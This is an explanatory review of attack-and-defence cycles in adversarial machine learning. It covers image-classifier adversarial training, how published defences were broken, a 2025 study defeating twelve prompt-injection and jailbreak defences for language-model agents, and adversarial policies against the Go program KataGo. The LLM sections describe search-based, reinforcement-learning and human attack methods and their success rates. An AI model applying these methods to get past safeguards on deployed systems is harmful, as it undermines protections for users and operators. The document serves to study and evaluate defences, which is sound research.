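# Repeated attack and defence in machine learning: how attackers are trained, how defences are updated, and whether the race settles

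## What happens in a round of attack and defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of the work repeats a cycle in which an attacker finds inputs that make a trained system fail, the developers train the system on those inputs, and someone attacks the new version. The field is older than the neural networks that now dominate it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight changes to a spam message could get it past a statistical filter. Image classifiers became the usual test case after 2014, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, joined them later. It is less clear whether many rounds of the cycle might produce a defender that no new attacker can beat, or only one that stops the attacks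 its developers trained it on.

The defender here is the model or system under attack. The attacker is the person, algorithm or other trained model that searches for the defender's failures. A round is one attack on a fixed defender followed by one update of that defender.

### One round with photographs

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The defender, a neural network called Inception v3, ranked the correct label first for 78.4% of the test photographs. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which leaves a picture looking much the same to a person.

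The attacker finds a harmful change using the same kind of calculation as training. Training computes which way to adjust each of the network's weights to reduce the error. When applied to the pixels, the calculation gives the direction to adjust each one to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. The one-step attack computes these directions once and changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, which reduced the network's accuracy to 27.2%.

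Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason why such small changes have such large effects. Suppose a unit adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε × *m* × *n*. Because an image has a great many inputs, the sum can change a lot even though no single input changes by more than ε.

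Kurakin and colleagues then trained the network with attacked images mixed into its training data, a method called adversarial training. Accuracy under the one-step attack rose by 47 points to 74.5%, while accuracy on untouched photographs fell by less than a point. They then attacked the retrained network in ten small steps, recomputing the directions after each. Its accuracy fell to 3.0%, about one point above the ordinary network's 1.8% under the same attack. Under a different multi-step attack, which pushes away from the right label rather than towards a particular wrong one, the retrained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one (23.5% against 26.4%).

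### What counts as a successful attack

Whether the ten-step result breaks the defence depends on the threat model, which defines what the defence was supposed to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) builds a threat model from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses much the same headings. In the ImageNet case the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8, and both attacks stay within that limit. An attack with a change of 30 would show that the defence has limited use, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break, since nobody claimed protection against it. A threat model that permitted only one-step attacks would describe no real attacker, because nothing prevents an attacker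 from taking ten steps.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge for language models. Some attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients (white-box access), some can only send inputs but see the probabilities of the outputs, and some see only the final text. The usual advice, which Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, except perhaps for a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Limits on what the attacker may change are harder to define for text than for pixels, and Tekeste and colleagues note that attacks on language models usually aren't restricted to small, bounded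 changes.

Attacks also differ in when they were made. A static attack predates the defence and does not change. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very limited value, since existing attacks and their settings were developed for existing defences and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons. A fresh attacker is trained against the finished defender and had no part in the defender's own training. That separation matters because adversarial training uses adaptive attacks throughout, and a defender can learn to resist specifically the attacker that trained it. If the attacker is a formula rather than a trained model, the nearest equivalent is to run the formula again on the finished network or, better, to run a formula that training did not use.

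Attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that reach the goal, or the share of test cases in which at least one of a stated number of attempts does. The two can differ widely. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, a hundred attempts on one case would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits, with each search starting from a random point within the allowed changes. With one start per digit, the network misread 6.8% of the digits, including the 1.2% it misread without any attack. With twenty starts, it misread 9.6%. If the starts had been independent draws, twenty would have raised the figure to about 76%, so most of the vulnerability is evidently in particular digits,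 and further starts on the others find little. Another defender may not show the same pattern, so a success rate needs to be reported with the number of attempts.

### The objective of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put attack and training into a single objective, which is easier to read in two lines:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\, W(\theta, x, y)$$

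The first line sits inside the second. Here $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on one image. Its result, $W$, is the worst-case loss for that image, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages $W$ over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that make this average as small as possible.

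The maximum is there because random testing can easily miss the worst case. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a system that fails once in a billion tries has about a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. Random noise also works poorly in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of the same size as the attacker's changes, the one-step attack still fooled them on 86% to 90% of digits. Training on the attack itself reduced this to 17.9%.

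If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no allowed attack works, whatever its method. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses the worst change that a search procedure finds. Mądry and colleagues search by projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps uphill on the loss and pulls the image back inside the allowed range after each one. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find much worse changes, though they concede that it does not rule out isolated changes that are far more harmful.

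The outer problem also lacks a guarantee. By Danskin's theorem, a training step that lowers the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the objective as a whole, but the theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss still fell steadily. In practice, adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. This estimate was far too low for the ImageNet network, whose training searched for the worst case with a single step.

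### Three cycles at different speeds

The fastest rounds of attack and defence happen within a single training run. In the ImageNet experiment, each machine read 32 photographs, replaced 16 of them with versions attacked using the network's current weights, took one training step, and began again with new photographs. The run lasted about 150,000 steps, of which the first 10,000 used no attacks, so the network went through about 140,000 rounds. Each round used new attacked images but the same method of attack, which is why the trained network could still be fooled by an attacker who altered each image in ten steps instead of one.

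A slower cycle runs between releases of a model. Users and attackers find ways around the current version, and the developer tries to block these before releasing the next. Nasr and colleagues recall an early case from the time of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Developers added short instructions to the text that steers the model, attackers learned to override them, and later defences used longer and more carefully optimised instructions. The attackers in this cycle include people, who can change their whole approach. The cycle also produces collections of old jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its rules forbid) and prompt injections (text planted in a model's input so that it follows instructions from someone not entitled to give them). Nasr and colleagues object that researchers now commonly test defences on these fixed collections. The attacks in them worked on some earlier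 model, so a good score shows resistance to the attackers of a previous round.

The third cycle takes place in the research literature, where one group publishes a defence and another breaks it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose inventors tried adaptive attacks on them rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the thirteen defences they examined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that a defence's inventor has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one working attack to refute the defence.

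### What moving second is worth

In the last two cycles, the defender usually commits to a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. A small table of invented numbers illustrates how much this hurts the defence. Each entry is the success rate of one attack against one defence.

| Invented example | Defence D1 | Defence D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attack A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose the defender must commit to one defence and the attacker can see it. The attacker answers D1 with A2, which succeeds at a rate of 0.8, and D2 with A1, which succeeds at a rate of 0.6. The defender's best choice is therefore D2, which limits the attacker to 0.6. If the attacker must commit first instead, the defender answers A1 with D1, holding the success rate to 0.1, and A2 with D2, holding it to 0.2. The attacker's best choice is then A2, with a success rate of 0.2. Changing only the order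 of play lowers the attacker's success rate by 0.4.

Moving second can never hurt in a game of this kind. Whoever moves second can always make the choice they would have made first, and may have something better. The min-max objective has the defender choosing first, which suits a model that sits in public while people probe it. A test on static attacks reverses the order, and the reversal can even change which defence looks better. Imagine that the developers built D1 to stop A1 and D2 to stop A2. Tested only on the attacks they were built for, D1 scores 0.1 and D2 scores 0.2, and D1 seems the better defence. Against an attacker free to choose, D1 concedes 0.8 and D2 only 0.6. (If the two sides keep answering each other's last move, their choices in this table go round in a circle, and a defender who picks at random between D1 and D2 can do better than 0.6.)

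### How to read a grid of versions

Several rounds produce several attackers and defenders, and researchers can test every attacker against every defender. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a small grid of such results for handwritten digits. Each entry is the network's error rate, so a higher number means a more successful attack.

| | Original network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
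| Attack computed on the original network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Attack computed on the adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The diagonal entries, 89.4% and 17.9%, pair each network with the attack computed on it and show how much harder the attacker's task became. The top right entry is for the old attack against the new defender. A low figure there means that the repair works against the attack that prompted it. A high figure, like the 0.6 for A1 against D2 in the invented table, means that an old attack works on the new version. In the bottom left entry, the new attack does less than half as much damage to the old defender as the old attack did, so adjusting to the new network did not make the attacker stronger in general.

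How to interpret a table's diagonal depends on who moved last. In the digit grid, each attack responds to a network, so the attacker moved last. The defender moved last in the invented table, where each defence responds to an attack, so the diagonal figures of 0.1 and 0.2 make the defender look stronger than it is. It is safer to judge a defender by the highest figure in its column. Each new attacker adds a row, which can raise that figure but never lower it.

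In the digit grid, the old attack does slightly better against the adversarially trained network (19.6%) than the attack computed on that network (17.9%). An attacker with access to the new network could reuse the old changes, so 17.9% must understate the network's weakness. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern, in which an attack made without access to the defended network beats one made with access, among the signs that the direct attack is failing for technical reasons and that the defence may be weaker than it looks.

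On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, Mądry and colleagues' results fell in the expected order, but with a much wider gap. Their adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of untouched images correctly. A seven-step attack computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network reduced accuracy to 86.0%. The same attack computed on the network itself reduced it to 50.0%, and a twenty-step version reduced it to 45.8%.

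## Why defences tested once fail against later attackers

Later attackers could not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network much below the originally reported figure, which is unusual for a published defence. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined it and eight other defences, all from papers at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each paper had set for the attacker, and still defeated six of the nine defences completely and one partly. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training.

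### Gradients that mislead the attack

The seven defences that failed all disrupted the gradient that the original papers' attacks followed to adjust each pixel, but changes that could fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues call this disruption obfuscated gradients.

Thermometer encoding, a defence that failed against a later attack, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the seventh digit turns to one only when the brightness passes 0.7. A tiny adjustment to the pixel usually changes nothing, so the calculated gradient is zero. A larger adjustment still changes the code and can still fool the network. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The inventors' own attack had left the network with 50% accuracy.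 The new attack left it with 1%, using changes half as large. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives alone.

Other defences add randomness, so a gradient computed on one random draw poorly predicts the gradient on the next. One such defence resized and padded every image at random, and its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero. A third group of defences passes the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it is calculated back through them. This happened with PixelDefend, which cleans up images with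 a generative model before classifying them. When Athalye and colleagues used a simple approximation of the long computation to calculate the gradient, PixelDefend's accuracy dropped from a reported 46% to 9%.

A defence's inventor can often spot the effect without building a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, random guessing finds harmful changes that a gradient-based attack missed, or loosening the limit on the change brings no more successes. Another sign is an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit, when the attacker could replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding showed a similar sign in its inventors' own results. Attacks computed on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack cut it only to 80%.

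### Adaptive tests that missed

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from three leading conferences, even though the inventors had run their own adaptive tests. They had chosen the defences for the variety of their ideas and expected at least one to hold. The table gives results for six of them on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 8 on the 0–255 scale, except for ensemble diversity, where the limit was between 2 and 3.

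| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

Adversarial training alone gives about as much accuracy as the last three defences, or more, even though they look like partial successes. Mixup inference was added to an adversarially trained network that already had 42.5% accuracy, and ME-Net did worse than the 40% or more that the same kind of network reaches with adversarial training alone. ME-Net's network was trained on attacks too weak to find its worst cases, which probably explains its lower accuracy.

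Many of the original tests failed for ordinary reasons. For example, the main attacks in the original tests of ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree in their errors, stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs of a second existing attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

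In other cases, the attack targeted the wrong part of the defence. One classifier computed four quantities for every possible label, and standard attacks targeted their sum. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four varied much between labels, and attacking that one alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%. Asymmetrical adversarial training has a separate detector for each label. Its inventors' attack used part of the limited change it could make to the image to raise several detectors' scores, although only the detector for the chosen label could reject the image.

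### One evaluation, step by step

The 2019 defence The Odds are Odd shows how Tramèr and colleagues worked. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. The defence adds random noise to an image and measures how the scores change, on the theory that noise changes the scores of attacked images much more than those of normal ones. The Odds are Odd reported detecting 71.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

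Tramèr and colleagues began by working out exactly what the defence measures. Write $m_i(x)$ for the lead of the chosen label over some other label $i$, that is, the difference between their scores. Up to some rescaling, the defence computes

$$D_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, m_i(x+\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the random noise. $D_i$ is the part of the lead that noise destroys. If it exceeds a threshold for any label $i$, the defence rejects the image.

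The formula explains why the defence caught existing attacks. Projected gradient descent maximises confidence, so it produces an abnormally large lead, and noise removes much of it. Other attacks make the smallest change that works, which leaves the image just over the boundary between two labels, where noise easily moves it back. With invented figures, a normal image might have a lead of 5 that noise reduces to 4.5, so $D_i$ is 0.5. The lead might drop from 20 to 8 for an overconfident attack and from 0.2 to −4 for a borderline one, giving 12 and 4.2. A threshold of 2 catches both attacks and lets the normal image through. The inventors had also tried an attack that averaged over the noise, but it still maximised confidence, so the leads were still too large.

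A successful attack therefore needs a wrong label with an ordinary lead. Tramèr and colleagues took a normal image $x_t$ of another class and searched for an allowed change that gives the attacked image the same scores:

$$\min_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} \lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the list of all the scores. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected only 17% of the attacked images. Averaging this new objective over the noise as well reduced detection to zero, and the defence then rejected normal images more often than attacked ones.

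If the attack had failed, the researchers would still have had to find out whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. For asymmetrical adversarial training, they doubled the number of attack steps to 200 and started from ten random points, but this lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Because of this small change and the simplicity of the defence, they believed 37% was close to the true accuracy under attack, though they still call it an empirical estimate. They also advise against reusing their attacks as a standard test, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, a widely used automated tool, had already been tested on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the researchers' hand-made attacks defeated completely.

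### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues did the same for twelve language-model defences, in a study that later went to USENIX Security 2026. Three work through the prompt: Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised protective instruction. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for the model. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

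All the attacks followed one loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the promising attempts and revise. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- A gradient method, which they used only against RPO, calculates which words to swap.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model gets a reward for texts that come closer to the goal and adjusts its own weights. It had 32 sessions of five tries on each case.
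- In the search method, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The next table shows the results of the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing prompt injection. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

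| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% success rate for attacks, but later attacks on the defence succeeded in 96% of cases. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO in 98% of cases, and against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

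The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. The fixed attack never worked on that model, even without a defence, so its failure against a defence is not evidence that the defence works. The search attack also succeeded less often, in about half the cases against Spotlighting and PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% without a defence to 39%.

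Data Sentinel shows how a short test can overstate a defence's strength. Its developers had trained the detector against an attacker, with a min-max objective of the kind described earlier. The reinforcement-learning attack did badly at first, had a few partial successes midway through training, and then improved quickly until it settled on a text that worked. An evaluator who stopped early would have reported a strong defence. Evaluations can also overstate an attack's success. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand for this reason.

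People were still better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. The best individual among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The three re-evaluations are not fully independent, because Carlini is an author of all three and Tramèr of two. However, twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences were broken in 2020 confirmed the results, and other groups have found the same pattern. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight prompt-injection defences in 2025, each with a success rate above 50%.

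### What survived, and what a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training has the best record among the defences in these studies, but the claims that held up were modest. Athalye and colleagues' attack left Mądry and colleagues' network with 47% accuracy, so the network misclassified more than half of the images. The other defence that held up trained a network partly on attacks made against an earlier one. Its inventors claimed only 16% accuracy, for changes about half as large, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The protection is also narrow, since a network trained against many small pixel changes gains only limited resistance to changes measured in some other way. Nasr and colleagues likewise expect language models to gain meaningful robustness only from training that optimises new attacks as it goes, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

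Certified methods replace the test with a proof. The 2018 study set aside two defences with provable guarantees, so their absence from the list of failures is no evidence in their favour. Their strength has to come from the proof itself. The simplest case is a classifier with two labels and a single linear layer, whose lead is $m(x) = w\cdot x + b$. If the attacker can shift each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst possible lead is

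$$\min_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} m(x+\delta) = m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain why small changes have large effects. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the lead can fall by at most 0.3. An image with a lead of 0.5 is therefore safe from every allowed change, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Deep networks have no such simple formula. Certification methods instead compute a value that the lead provably cannot fall below. If this value is above zero, the image has a certificate. If it is below zero, either an attack exists or the calculation was too cautious, and the method can't tell which. Attacks err in the opposite direction, because a search can miss a harmful change that exists. The true figure lies between the two:

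$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the best known attack}$$

A certificate guarantees that an image's label will stay the same under any change in $\mathcal{S}$, but that label may be wrong to begin with. The guarantee doesn't cover uncertified images or changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Some certificates rely on random sampling and hold only with a stated probability.

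The last limit, on what kinds of change count, matters most for text. Erase-and-check, a certified jailbreak defence, examines shortened versions of a prompt as well as the whole, so that padding can't hide a request the defence would otherwise catch. But Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that an attacker can write a fluent new prompt instead. The MELON paper has "provable" in its title, yet Nasr and colleagues found that the defence relies on the attacker not knowing its hidden test.

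Some designs get a comparable guarantee from ordinary software. CaMeL has the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions can't alter the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases, though they note that the approach suits only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and similar systems against an attacker who knows their rules, and leaves open whether they would hold. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The surrounding program also had a filter that checked each reply before it reached the user, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is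 encouraging, but the filter had a narrow job and the test doesn't prove that it can't be beaten.

### Whether the attacker is realistic

A common objection is that no real attacker has this much access, skill or patience. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, accordingly limits its claims to a threat model of static attacks and treats adaptive ones as an extra capability. It also reports trying an adaptive attack, which never got enough feedback to improve, and does not present that failure as evidence of robustness.

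The objection about access applies only partly to the 2025 study. The search attack did not need the model's weights, but against detectors it received their confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. It beat MELON on one model in 76% of cases with no knowledge of the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge. The people in the competition did not know that a defence might be present.

Attackers also need less skill than they used to. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote each attack by hand and argued that no automated tool could replace this work. Five years later, a general search run by a language model did much of it. Anyone can also reuse an attack once a skilled person has published it.

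The objection about the number of attempts is harder to dismiss. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. When the search attack in the 2025 study succeeded, it typically needed far fewer than its 800 queries, with a median of 13 to 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. But the query budget can make a large difference against stronger models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. In one of the 2025 competition's tasks, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. With a drop like that, an operator who notices failed attempts and blocks the sender could get real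 protection. The protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy, and a defence that depends on limiting attempts should include that limit in its threat model.

### Re-tests in 2026

JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal activity. Its inventors reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings on Llama-3-8B, including attacks they had modified to get past the detector. Derya and Sunar re-tested it with their own attack, which got past the detector in 46.2% of cases on average over five configurations, and in 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour, their attack succeeded in up to 30.7% of cases. As in 2020, outsiders made a better adaptive attack than the defence's inventors had.

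*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several prompt-injection defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign from the 2025 study. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than in the 2025 study, but the models and attacks differ, so they don't show that the defences have become stronger. The paper also proposes a rival defence, so its authors have a reason to want the older ones to do badly.

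These re-tests cover defences from earlier years, and outside tests of defences first published in 2026 are hard to find. Derya and Sunar propose one such defence, which checks the model's internal activity at several layers instead of one. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took thirteen times the computation. So far that figure rests on the inventors' own attack, as JBShield's 0% attack success rate once did.

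## Nine rounds in the game of Go

Most of the re-tests described so far end when the defence fails. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) kept testing new defences after earlier ones failed. They studied KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. New attackers beat each successive repair by KataGo's developer, David Wu, every version from the team's own nine rounds of attack and defence, and a neural network of a different design.

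### Why Go should favour the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, which gives it fewer options than an attacker who can change the pixels of a photograph or the wording of a prompt. Making an image classifier robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas Go has no inherent trade-off of this kind, because perfect play would also be robust to attacks.

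KataGo also starts from a very high level. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network takes a position, proposes promising moves and estimates who will win. The search then plays out possible continuations, adding positions to a tree and using the network to evaluate each one. Each step is called a visit. With one visit, KataGo plays the network's first choice. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with 64 visits per move, the network of December 2023 exceeds the highest human rating on record. More visits can also expose a trap that the network alone would miss, so an attacker's win rate means little without the defender's visit count. The attackers in the results below used 600 visits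 per move.

### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had found the weakness that the later defences tried to remove. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights, and KataGo stayed fixed during the attack. The attacker began with random weights and learned from games against KataGo, using only its own moves as training examples. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

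The first successful attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early, so the game ended with the attacker ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found the cyclic attack, which is much harder to remove.

The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. Meanwhile, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures all of it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. An amateur can avoid the loss by capturing the small inner group first.

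This attacker won 97% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. But the attacker loses to human amateurs, so it can't be beating KataGo by playing better Go in general.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and an author of both papers, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin received a two-stone head start when he played ordinary Go in 2026.

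### Wu's repairs and the attackers that followed

KataGo learns by playing games against itself. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of these games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Go players online found more cyclic positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as these were added. By May 2023, the attacker that had prompted this change won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

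Tseng and colleagues continued the sequence with KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received about three times as much of this adversarial training. They trained two attackers against it. One used a cyclic attack, and the other found a new one, the gift attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a bigger, oblong ring, and KataGo again lost most of its games.

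| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
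| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big-ring cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big-ring cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to take one back. Superko forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves as illegal under superko, but the rule almost never affects the right move in ordinary games, which may be why the network makes so little use of that input. KataGo needs less search to detect this mistake than to detect a cyclic attack, and the gift attacker's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits.

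The win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 65% to 75% after the first repair, but this doesn't mean that KataGo was getting weaker. The big-ring attacker was probably just better, since it also did better against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits than the attacker trained for that network (35% compared with 27%). None of the later cyclic attackers matched the original's 97%, and the one trained against the December 2023 network made nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repairs had blocked some variants of the attack and left a narrower set that still worked.

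The last attack in the sequence took little compute to find. The big-ring attacker started from the one trained against the May 2023 network and needed another 293 GPU-days of training, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training between December 2023 and May 2024 used about 8,000 GPU-days, mostly for ordinary play.

### Making the defender harder in steps

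An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so Tseng and colleagues gave each one a curriculum, a schedule of increasingly difficult opponents. In most runs the defender began with between one and 16 visits per move, and the number doubled whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, usually 75%. The threshold rose to 90% at around 256 or 512 visits, because each further doubling greatly increases the computation needed for training games, so it makes sense for the attacker to learn what it can at lower visit counts first.

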